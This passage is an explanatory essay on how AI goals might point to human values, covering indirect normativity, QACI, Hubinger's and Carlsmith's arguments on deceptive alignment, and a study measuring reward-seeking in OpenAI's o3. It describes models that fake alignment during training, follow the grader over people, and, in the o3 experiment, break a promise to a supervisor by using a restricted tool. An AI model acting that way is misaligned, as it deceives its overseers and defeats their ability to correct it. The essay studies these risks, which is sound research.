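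The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results. Wentworth thinks this would work for ideal reasoners with accurate world-models and unlimited computing power. Real people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions don't fit into their picture of the world. A premodern thinker, for example, would have had no concept of genetic engineering.

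Several proposals give the human judge more help. In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from other people who have the same kind of help. In debate, AI systems argue about an option in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people specify what they want with the help of powerful AI agents that they aligned earlier by the same method. The helpers provide extra information, but people still set the standard for a good answer.

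Debate looks promising if every bad option has a flaw that someone can put into words. Armstrong has suggested a hypothesis of this kind, that there are no indescribable hellworlds. If it is false, some terrible plan could survive every objection a judge can understand.

### What people would conclude after reflection

People often correct their own mistakes when they have more time and information, so a pointer could lead to the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. Demski briefly defines it as what people would think if they were a little smarter, knew a little more, and had spent longer growing up together. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) calls it a candidate for the best solution but warns that such candidates may be very difficult to implement.

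The general approach is called indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make the idea precise. His construction places a simulated human in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopts whatever values that human eventually settles on. Christiano doesn't consider it an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

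*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the construction to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is short and exact, but n is very hard to compute. The hope is that an AI could at least approximate the answer.

With this kind of pointer, an AI only has to run its model of Alice's planner forwards, to predict what she would write after a year of thought. An extractor for ordinary behaviour has to run the planner backwards, from what she did to what she wanted. The forward prediction requires an accurate model of how she thinks, mistakes included, but the AI doesn't need to know which parts are mistakes. Predicting her ordinary behaviour better would only let the AI imitate her, but predicting what she would write after a year of thought gives the AI what it needs. The information about which parts of her thinking are mistakes comes partly from Alice's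 judgement of her own earlier thinking and partly from the designers, who assume that her conclusions under the chosen conditions are the ones that count.

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, is a more recent construction. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists it as a way to implement long reflection or coherent extrapolated volition. It works as follows:

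1. Before the AI begins to pursue any goal, a simple program generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to a person's computer.
2. The person spends a day with the file and then sends back another file, called the answer. Until it arrives, the AI does nothing.
3. The AI then considers what the person would have answered if the question had been different. A new question might ask for a utility function that represents human values.
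4. If one day isn't enough, the person can pass on notes. The next hypothetical question contains those notes, so a chain of single days can amount to years of work.
5. The chain ends when an answer begins with an agreed phrase and continues with a piece of formal mathematics. The AI treats that mathematics as its goal.

The random file is useless as a message, but it marks a place where another message could have been, and it is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else by chance. The earlier estimate of 327 bits for an address implies that the observable universe has about 2^327 places where the file could be. If each held one random file of 1,000 bits, the chance that any of them matched this one would be about 2^(327 − 1,000) = 2^(−673).

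The AI still needs a locator that finds the file in a model of the physical world. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, use a simplicity prior for this. Their locator is a pair of programs. One splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts a different file in its place. Pairs get more weight if they are short and run quickly. Information shared by several locators counts only once toward their complexity. For instance, once one program specifies how to read a particular laptop's memory from the underlying physics, locating each further file on that laptop takes only a date and a range of memory.

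Deliberate copies of the file are a bigger danger than accidental ones, since someone could plant a copy next to a false answer. To make this harder, Leake and Persson have the locator choose the closest matching states in time. They also give the AI two large bodies of data, which might include its own code and a copy of Wikipedia, and require the question to come between them. They discuss the possibility that the AI is in a simulation someone else controls, but have no clear remedy for it.

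QACI's locator takes a lot of work to specify, but its extractor does very little because it only reads the answer as mathematics. QACI is also a fixed pointer, since the person's day with the question is over before the AI starts to act. The AI therefore can't improve its score by changing that person's mind. It has a reason to predict the answers accurately, because a false prediction would give it the wrong goal.

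The main weakness is that reflection can go wrong. If each day in a chain has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that nobody later catches, a chain of 1,000 days has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of staying free of such errors. The person could compare fifty chains with different starting prompts, which would reveal independent errors but not a bias they all share. Critics of indirect normativity also point out that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings. A year alone with a computer might lead Alice to different conclusions from a year among friends, and the designers would have to choose between them.

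In Leake and Persson's version, the answer scores the AI's actions instead of states of the world, which leaves the person who is reflecting to work out how decisions should be made. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers a similar change and leaves open whether it is a satisfactory substitute for maximising the expected value of the world.

### Things that exist only in a person's picture of the world

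Wentworth raises a difficulty that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. Alice cares about trees, cars and other people, all of which her brain infers from light and sound. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*, and Wentworth argues that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world. An extractor therefore has to express Alice's values in terms that the AI's world-model also contains, not just output a number for each situation.

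A latent variable can fail to give the AI a usable target in three ways:

- It may not correspond to anything in the AI's model or in the physical world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about it.
- The person may never have estimated it. Alice can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai whom she will never think about.
- The person's observations may not determine it. She may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, without ever finding out whether this is so.

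The stranger in Mumbai also shows why behaviour contains so little information. Suppose Alice's utility is a sum over many people,

u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + f_n(X_n),

where X_i is how person i is doing and f_i is how much Alice cares about it. If a choice affects only the third person, she can compare her options by looking at f₃ alone. This is efficient, and Wentworth thinks people do something like it, but the choice then reveals nothing about the other terms. If nothing Alice does affects the stranger, no record of her choices will show that she cares.

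Wentworth concludes that an AI that uses Alice's model of the world will share her mistakes about how it works, but a better model may not contain the variables she cares about.

Demski illustrates the dilemma with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden cause of many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Modeling five symptoms that all affect each other takes ten links, one for each pair, while a model with one hidden cause needs only five, one for each symptom. With twenty symptoms, the numbers are 190 and 20. A brain that prefers short descriptions therefore has a reason to invent the hidden cause. An AI that can keep track of all 190 links might have no variable for depression, even though the people it serves still want to get rid of it.

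The AI shouldn't respond by convincing people that depression is gone, or by adopting their cruder model and treating depression less effectively. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the AI's model and theirs. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but that a good translation may not exist, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one.

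Demski's alternative starts from the beliefs of the person who needs help. Alice might trust a distinguished psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can, even though she can't understand the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, she might believe that an AI's estimate of something she cares about correlates with the true value. The proposal relies on this correlation, as Alice judges it, rather than on agreement between the AI's estimate and hers, which the AI could achieve by deceiving her. The missing information comes from people's views about what makes a judge reliable.

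Some discoveries would upset those views too. Demski imagines a society that justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the wish to keep ancestral ghosts happy. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values without the old justification, drop them all, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. An AI might predict which they would do first, but they might not trust that first reaction. They would want time to think, so this problem leads back to the difficulties of reflection.

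One reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggested treating a person, Alice, as someone who is still learning. She doesn't have one fixed model of the world, so her values should apply to every hypothesis she might come to accept. The AI could then adopt her starting beliefs as well as her utility function. The reviewer argues that the AI could still do better than Alice, despite sharing her beliefs and values, because it has access to different observations and actions, including a computer that effectively lets it consider more hypotheses than she can.

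### Assumptions that the designers supply

Armstrong responds to his own theorem by openly choosing some normative assumptions and building them in. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions, definitions and methods.

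The agenda starts from what Armstrong calls *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes within a mental model by varying one thing and keeping the rest the same. For example, someone who avoids an alley may picture walking down it with and without getting mugged. Armstrong assumes that such comparisons are preferences, and he admits that nothing in the universe forces this choice. The theorem doesn't rule the method out, because the theorem concerns behaviour and these comparisons happen in a person's head.

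People have few comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI also considers what they would think if somebody asked them a short, ordinary question. A long conversation could create new preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the method then sorts the partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down into a single utility function. The higher levels contain preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.

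Suppose Alice thinks running tonight would be better than watching television, and this comparison has a weight of 2. She also thinks resting after work would be better than exercising, with a weight of 3, so the assistant lets her rest. But she wants to be someone who keeps her resolutions. If this wish doubles the weight of running, running wins by 4 to 3. If the designers let such wishes raise a weight by only 40%, running reaches 2.8 and rest wins. So the assumptions that separate Alice's wants from her weaknesses are now in the rules for combining weights.

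The method also tries to correct for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI records the wish to be happy and respected. It may then steer them away from that person if their expectation is wrong. Armstrong hopes that many versions of the rules will avoid disaster, partly because people have strong general preferences against disasters. He aims for an adequate result and distrusts elegant ones, since a designer might sacrifice real preferences for elegance. When he published the agenda, he gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

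The hardest step is to extend comparisons from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. A commenter on the agenda values positive conscious experiences but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and doubts that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet, and placed the difficulty in an earlier part of the agenda, which connects the symbols in a person's head to things in the world. His later work focuses on this kind of problem. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes it as extending a concept sensibly when circumstances change, as physicists did with "mass" when they adopted special relativity, or as people do when they decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

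### Using some values to infer others

People can often make such extensions for one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. He argues that most values in what looks like a disorderly list are means to more basic ones, and that a learner can use these connections to fill gaps.

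In his formula, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus its effect on everything else that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum over other outcomes x of (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o) − P(x if not o)).

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives catching the flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0, and she thinks vaccination would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. Vaccination is then worth −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6 to her, or 5 if she dislikes the injection enough to give it −1. Given how she feels about the flu, a learner could infer this without seeing her get vaccinated. It could also infer from seeing her get vaccinated that she wants to avoid the flu. A standard inverse reinforcement learner might conclude instead that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

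The formula could shorten a description of someone's values considerably. Listing the values of a million outcomes at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits. If 100 basic values generate the whole list, the description takes 1,600 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the person's beliefs about causes and effects. A learner with a good world-model already has a rough version of those beliefs. De Font-Reaulx goes further, claiming that human values aren't irreducibly complex, but his argument concerns values that derive from others. He doesn't establish how many basic values there are, or how long a program must be to recognise them.

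The structure doesn't make the planner unnecessary either. To infer Miriam's values from her visit to the clinic, the learner has to assume that she acts effectively on her beliefs. If it assumes the same about Alice and her television, it will infer that she likes television and then infer further values to explain why. The structure also can't determine the sign of a reward function, because reversing every basic value in the formula reverses every derived value and leaves all the connections between them intact.

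De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on what a person wants or on what they would want with better information, and no amount of structure can answer this. Someone may want to smoke only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless. An AI that understood this perfectly would still have to decide whether to bring the cigarettes.

### Borrowing a function that already exists

Large language models have learned a lot about how people judge wants and mistakes. If a person tells one that she meant to run but watched television because she was exhausted, it will probably treat the television as a lapse. A designer could therefore point to such a model and use its judgements as the reward. The planner would then be somewhere in the model's weights, and the missing information would come from its training text and human feedback.

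In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett used OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue that one part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than expected. That part is producing a function that rates how good any outcome is and that people can read and use. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty of this with a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building. A machine that only maximised her distance from the building might throw her out of it, because the wish left out her health and everything else that mattered. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person.

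Barnett later argued that even if human values are very complex, an AI doesn't need another copy of them if a usable function already exists. It only needs to care about maximising "this function", and a pointer to a function on a computer is short. Arbital had already suggested that a function which works out human values from evidence might be much shorter than one which lists them, but added that as of 2017 every formal proposal had failed.

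Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone at Yudkowsky's institute had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand those values. Many readers thought he had, and much of the dispute consists of correcting that misreading. The remaining disagreement is about how useful a short pointer is.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the complexity of values matters because the values have to get inside the AI. He said a perfect evaluator outside the AI might simplify some approaches, but nobody knows how to make an AI aim at the evaluator, or at anything else in particular. He also denied that anyone can simply connect a function to an AI, because the function has to take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button. The intervention argument therefore applies to the function too.

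Demski partly answers the point about the button by noting that an AI has no incentive to seize it if the AI applies the function to the predicted results of its plans, much like the gridworld agent that left its reward tiles alone. But this works only if the function is already part of the AI's planning. The function also has to judge the predicted world from some description of it. If the function is a language model that reads text, a summary that leaves out the genocide will get a good score, as Wentworth's pictures did.

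Barnett replied that he is more optimistic about supervision than Yudkowsky is, because evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it and people can use other AI tools to monitor the system they are training. He also thinks an average person's level of judgement should count as adequate, since Yudkowsky's original examples required no more. Other critics wouldn't trust a language model of that period in this role, because people could trick it and it sometimes made things up. A standard that is good enough for answering questions may be too low for a system that searches for whatever gets the highest score.

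Another participant in the dispute compared using the short pointer to using a published genetics program. Alice, now a biologist, wants cells that will grow into meat in a vat, which takes about 500 specific genetic changes. Bob tells her that the target has become simple because somebody has published a program that scores any genome for this purpose, and she only has to point to it. Alice answers that a short command on her laptop doesn't help if she has no way to get the 500 changes into a cell. The relevant measure is how hard it is for the process that makes cells to reach the target.

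The comparison also depends on the choice of language. "Maximise this function" is short in a programming language on a computer that stores the function. It may not be short, or even expressible, in terms of the changes that training makes to an AI's goals. However, the complexity of values matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than it first appears to. If designers had no influence over an AI's goals, and those goals were in effect a random string of bits, simple values would be almost as hopeless a target as complex ones, because even a 100-bit target would come up only once in 2^100 tries.

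Barnett's defenders say that this describes an earlier period, when nobody had any idea how to use what a system has learned to direct its behaviour. They point to several proposals for selecting an AI's goals from concepts it has already learned, and to language models that behave well when asked. Their opponents answer that good behaviour on request shows that a model can compute the right function, and that the open problem is to make this function serve as the model's goals.

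## Does training a neural network favour descriptions, pointers or neither?

Programmers shape a neural network's goals indirectly, by choosing the training data and a way to score the network's outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights in small steps that improve the score. If two networks would score equally well on everything in training, which one gradient descent produces depends on the *inductive biases* of training. These are tendencies to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well.

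*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training much like Bayes' rule. A pattern of thought becomes more common the more it leads to behaviour that training selects, but how common it ends up also depends on its prior probability.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, asks which goals this prior favours. He illustrates the problem with a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Given shapes with the colours swapped, the network sorts them by colour, although sorting by outline would have fitted the training data just as well.

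### Three models with the same training score

Hubinger assumes training so varied and difficult that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Three kinds of model would then get a perfect score:

- An *internally aligned* model has the training objective written into its own goal.
- A *corrigibly aligned* model has a goal that points to the objective, so it works out what its trainers want and does that.
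- A *deceptively aligned* model has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins for ever. It works out that training will change it if it scores badly, so it does what its trainers want until it can safely stop.

He compares them to three people who follow the Bible, an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows it because he doesn't want to go to hell.

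Three different assistants could book the same meals for Alice. The first could contain a full account of her tastes, the second could aim at "what Alice wants", and the third could pursue gold coins and book good meals only while the engineers can retrain it.

### Why Hubinger counts only the bits in the goal

Hubinger pictures each model as a world-model, a procedure for planning and a goal. To do well in training, all three models must understand the world equally well and plan equally well, so he assumes that they have the same world-model and the same planning procedure. Then

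K(model) ≈ K(world-model) + K(planning procedure) + K(goal),

and only the last term differs between them. The internally aligned model's goal has to contain the whole training objective. The corrigibly aligned model's goal has to specify a source that always leads to the right objective. The deceptively aligned model can have the simplest long-term goal there is, because any such goal gives it a reason to comply.

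Suppose these goals take 200,000, 2,000 and 20 bits. If the trainers' objective became ten times as complicated, the first figure would rise to about 2,000,000, but the last would still be 20. Hubinger concludes that once the objective is complicated enough, a preference for simplicity favours deception.

He reaches the same ranking by counting. There is essentially one way to have the trainers' objective and a handful of equivalent ways to point at it, but a huge number of long-term goals would give a model reason to act as though it shared that objective. The more options would work, the fewer bits it takes to specify one.

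Several people in Hubinger's audience objected that a deceptive model must be more complex, because it needs both its own goal and a plan for deceiving its trainers. Hubinger answered that the plan takes no space in the weights, the permanent numbers that define the network. The model can work out the plan each time it runs and hold it only in the activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing an input, so deception requires more computing time rather than a longer description.

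That makes the deceptively aligned model the slowest of the three. Before it starts a task, it has to reason that it wants gold coins, that it will get more of them later if it survives training, and that it should therefore do the task well. The internally aligned model starts the task immediately, and the corrigibly aligned model only has to look up what its goal points to.

How much this matters depends on how training penalises slowness. Under the speed prior described earlier, a model that runs 10% longer loses only log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits, and one that runs twice as long loses one bit. Neither penalty would overcome a lead of even ten bits. In practice, as Hubinger notes, a network's size usually sets a hard limit on its computation, so the extra steps incur no penalty if they fit within that limit.

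He also doubts that developers could favour speed more strongly and still have a useful system. In a machine translation experiment, the smallest network that fitted the training data perfectly made the worst predictions on new data, while larger ones did better. He infers that real data follow simple rules that may take a lot of computation to apply. One reader replied that computing power is always scarce, so training should still favour the faster of two models that generalise equally well. That could help the faster model overcome a small lead by the slower one, but it is no reason to expect it to overcome a large lead.

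### The duckling's pointer

Comparing lengths assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards that view but also considers the possibility that the route matters. If it does, gradient descent favours changes that improve the score quickly, so it is unlikely to reach even a simple model if getting there takes many difficult steps.

On this account, a model begins with rough substitutes for the objective, such as a detector for things that look like gold coins. As it learns about the world, it soon understands what its trainers want more accurately than these substitutes capture, but it still acts on the substitutes. One way to close this gap is to replace them with a pointer to the relevant part of the world-model. But training then has to get the pointer right, which Hubinger compares to a duckling learning to follow its mother.

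A newly hatched duckling finds its mother by following the first thing it sees. This pointer is short and usually works, but if a person hatches the egg, the duckling follows the person. It would go on following the person even if it learned which bird was its mother, because its goal is the first thing it saw. Similarly, a model might point to whatever a certain computer contains, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. Each of these can differ from what the trainers want, so each lowers the score on some task, and training may need many corrections to find a pointer that always works.

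A duckling with an unrelated long-term goal would not have this difficulty. It would follow its mother as soon as it learned that training rewards ducklings for doing so, and its behaviour would always be as good as its understanding allowed. Hubinger thinks gradient descent could produce such a goal with one small change, by extending an existing goal from "get gold coins in this round" to "get gold coins for ever".

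A commenter on the talk doubted that this change is small, because the model first has to be able to represent and plan for the distant future, and some of its early goals may not make sense over long periods. For example, a habit of wrapping up the work and presenting it is useful only near the end of a task.

Hubinger also thinks a model is unlikely to end up with a pointer to the reward signal. "Reward signal" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and either may be complicated to specify in terms of what the model knows about. Trainers could also change the bits in the computer while keeping their instructions the same, and penalise a model that followed the bits. However, as with Alice's ratings, a pointer to the final score that the testers record would pass every such test. The thorough training he assumes therefore removes a bad pointer only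 where the trainers can make the final score differ from what it points to.

### Can all three models share one pointer?

The same commenter made a more basic objection to the comparison of lengths. A deceptively aligned model has to do what training rewards, so its world-model must represent what training rewards. Its planning procedure must also be able to refer to that representation, or the model couldn't plan to score well. An aligned model can use the same reference as its goal. "Do what training rewards" should then take about as few bits as "collect gold coins for ever", which also refers to something in the world-model.

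In terms of conditional description length, Hubinger penalises the aligned models for information that all three models already contain. If the representation takes 200,000 bits and a reference to it takes 20, the aligned model needs only the extra 20. If the representation isn't part of the common world-model, however, the deceptively aligned model has to store something extra, and Hubinger's assumption that the world-models are equal fails.

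Hubinger replied at first that every model needs to contain knowledge of what its trainers want, but that only the corrigibly aligned model needs to store a pointer to this knowledge in its weights, since a deceptive model can construct the pointer when it runs. The commenter couldn't see how a world-model could contain the knowledge without containing anything to point to.

They settled this in a later conversation. Hubinger argued that if training selects only for simplicity, the world-model might contain little more than the laws of physics. The planning procedure would derive everything else from them at run time, including that people exist and what they want. A short pointer would then have no stored representation of the objective to refer to. A model with a simple goal could still work out at run time that it was in training and that it should comply. The only way they knew to make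 a model reliably pursue the objective for its own sake was to write the whole objective into its goal. The commenter accepted this.

The answer works best for an idealised learner with enormous computing power, because deriving Alice's taste in soup from the laws of physics takes far more computation than any real network can do. Real networks instead store many facts and concepts in their weights, and the original objection still applies to them.

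The conclusion may be too strong even for the idealised learner. By the earlier estimate, an address in a universe with one definite history takes about 327 bits, and a goal could combine such an address with an extractor. The extractor is short if the address leads to the number that a grading program writes down, and much longer if it leads to Alice. So a bare world-model favours a simple unrelated goal, but the next shortest option is probably a pointer to the grader, which takes hundreds of bits however complicated the objective is.

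### How large is the difference, and in what units?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds that these arguments are often vague about what "simple" means. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language, and Carlsmith isn't sure when the difference between languages is small enough to ignore. He prefers to count the parameters (the weights) that a network uses to encode the algorithm, because training has a limited number of them to use. He also warns against calling an outcome simple merely because it is probable. Even if there are more ways to be a deceptive model than an aligned one, a particular deceptive model doesn't necessarily run a simpler algorithm.

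Carlsmith is also not convinced that the two models differ only in their goals. A deceptive model has to reason about when to comply and when to defect, which might take extra parameters as well as extra time. The training objective might also be much simpler than human values. If developers train a model to collect gold coins in each round, or to predict the next word of a text, the internally aligned model has little to encode.

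He estimates that the possible saving is small even for complex concepts. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. The model also has to represent honesty anyway to understand what its trainers want, so the real saving is only the difference between using one existing concept as a goal and using another.

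Carlsmith considers whether complex concepts are harder to point to. A model might keep its concepts in a numbered list, with "pleasure" at position 15 and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at position 125,355. Specifying the position would then take about 4 bits for "pleasure" and 17 for "wabi-sabi". Nobody knows whether networks store concepts like this. But if some concepts are easier to turn into goals than others, deception has an advantage, because training can arrive at the easiest goal that leads to compliance.

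To estimate an upper limit for this advantage, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. An average pointer then needs no more than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, an aligned model with an average pointer uses at most 50 more parameters than the simplest deceptive model. In a trillion-parameter model, that is one twenty-billionth of the total.

Whether that is negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work, which raises the score. Saving fifty parameters out of a trillion would have almost no effect on the score. But under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an algorithm's probability regardless of how large the rest of the model is, so a 50-bit difference gives odds of about 10^15 to 1.

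Hubinger uses bits of the second kind. He says developers may be able to overcome a 10-bit lead for the deceptive model with modest changes to training, while a 10,000-bit lead might require a completely different way of training. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but he would be surprised if the gap were as small as one or two bits in either direction. When asked for probabilities, he gave about a 90% chance that continuing to scale up reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually lead to deceptive alignment, but told readers not to take the figure too seriously.

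Carlsmith also points out that if training selects only for simplicity and its history doesn't affect the result, a deceptive model should have the simplest long-term goal available, even one that never came up in training. A model trained to collect gold coins might have the hidden goal of maximising hydrogen. Like most people who discuss such models, Carlsmith expects goals more closely connected to the training tasks. But if prominence in training makes a goal easier to adopt, the trainers' objective and the reward should also be easier to adopt, since both are very prominent there.

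### What the network learns first

The route matters most if a pointer can form before the conditions for deception are in place. In *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023), David Wheaton argued that it probably can. A language model gains concepts such as helpfulness and honesty by learning to predict text, before developers train it to pursue goals. When goal training begins, gradient descent can connect the model's behaviour to an existing concept of what its trainers want. Deception benefits the model only once it has goals that reach beyond the current task and knows that it is in training. If the pointer is working well by then, becoming deceptive does not improve the model's score.

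Hubinger agrees with much of this. He also expects most of training to go into understanding the world, and in 2022 he guessed that models trained only to predict text would not be deceptive, because their objective is so simple. He disagrees about more complex objectives, where he expects the model to learn about its own training while its pointer still needs many corrections. At that point, he thinks, a long-term goal offers a faster improvement than further corrections to the pointer.

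The commenter on his talk gave a reason to side with Wheaton. A model learns a concept partly because it is useful, and the concept of what its trainers want is useful mainly as a goal. The model's understanding of that concept and the concept's influence on its behaviour should then improve together, so the large gap between understanding and action that Hubinger describes might never appear. However, a language model also learns about people's wishes because this helps it predict what they write, so it could acquire the concept before using it as a goal.

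In the toy model from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a tendency's initial advantage grows during reinforcement learning ("rich-get-richer" dynamics), which is a related reason to care about a model's condition before that training starts. Training can reward only what a model does, so a tendency that guides many of its early attempts has more chances to be reinforced. A pointer that is slightly more common at the start could displace alternatives that would have scored just as well.

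The order of learning could favour bad pointers too. If a model learns from text that graders exist, and it can guess what they reward, "do what the grader rewards" may be available to it as early as "do what people want". So the order of learning can explain why a model might learn a pointer rather than an unrelated goal, but not why it would learn the pointer that developers intended.

### Simplicity bias in trained networks

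There is good evidence that training favours simple functions, but much less evidence about whether it favours simple goals. Mingard and colleagues compared training a network by gradient descent with drawing weights at random from the usual starting distribution and keeping only the networks that fit the data. Hubinger reports that the probability of getting a given network was similar either way, which suggests that much of the bias towards simplicity exists before gradient descent begins. Carlsmith, who had not looked into the evidence in depth, describes later work by Mingard which found that random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. This agrees with a computer science result called the Levin bound.

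In *grokking*, another often-cited example, a network learning arithmetic performs badly on new problems for a long time, then suddenly finds the exact rule. But a participant in one of Hubinger's talks reported that this doesn't happen without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The preference for the rule therefore comes at least partly from a penalty that developers chose to add.

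Other results suggest that the route training takes matters. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on exactly the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways. In reinforcement learning, one run may succeed while another with an identical set-up learns almost nothing. The data also matter. Image networks often recognise objects by texture instead of shape. One reader of Hubinger's talk attributed this to the common practice of training them on small random crops, which rarely show a whole shape, and wrote that networks learn to use shape when the crops are more natural.

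For reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) connects simplicity to regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. It measures a policy's complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, a number that depends on the shape of the regret function around that policy. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld experiment, this happened in steps, with regret falling sharply and complexity rising at the same points in training.

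On this picture, a network becomes more complex when that reduces its regret, which helps to explain why early goals are crude. It doesn't explain which of Hubinger's three models training would produce, because by assumption all three have the same regret in training. The local learning coefficient also doesn't measure the length of a program for the agent's goal, so a low value doesn't show that the goal is short to write down.

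### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can detect a pointer by changing what the model believes about the thing pointed to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to look for *reward-seeking*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its work) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

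Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented a claim about the grader as established fact. Telling a model directly what its grader likes is a less reliable test, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. Each set of claims had about 4,600 documents, totalling roughly 10 million tokens (words and pieces of words). The documents described only what the grader rewards and never showed a model acting on that information, so the trained model had no such behaviour to copy.

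Early trials were ambiguous because a model that learned that its grader liked a certain style of code might adopt the style either to please the grader or because it assumed that users would like it too. So Højmark and colleagues always gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred a style and users preferred its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies followed the grader, they would write code in opposite styles. The researchers repeated this with the developer, represented by OpenAI's leadership, in place of the users, and with an invented European law as a control.

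To check that the method could find a known answer, they first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method showed that each version sided most strongly with the party it had learned to please. Another version of gpt-oss-120b, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward, followed the grader much more than the original model did. The average difference between the two copies rose from 33 percentage points to 86. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team. This matched Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

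The main subjects were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Results changed little in comparisons that left out the grader, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

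Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. Some documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others claimed the reverse. The table shows what a model with each goal would do if it believed the documents, and what two versions of o3 did in about 300 trials per condition.

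| What guides the model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty written into its goal | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| Pointer to what leadership wants | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| Pointer to what the grader rewards | Breaks it | Keeps the promise |
| Unrelated goal, while the grader can affect its future | Breaks it | Keeps the promise |
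| Early version of o3 | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| Late version of o3 | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, but multiplied the odds for the late version by about 68. The late version behaved much as a model with a pointer to the grader would. A model firmly committed to honesty would have kept its promise whatever the documents said about the grader.

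Its behaviour fits an unrelated goal just as well, since a model with such a goal would also try to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other objective. The experiment is therefore evidence against both written-in honesty and a pointer to the developer, in this model and on this task, but it doesn't show which of the remaining two rows applies.

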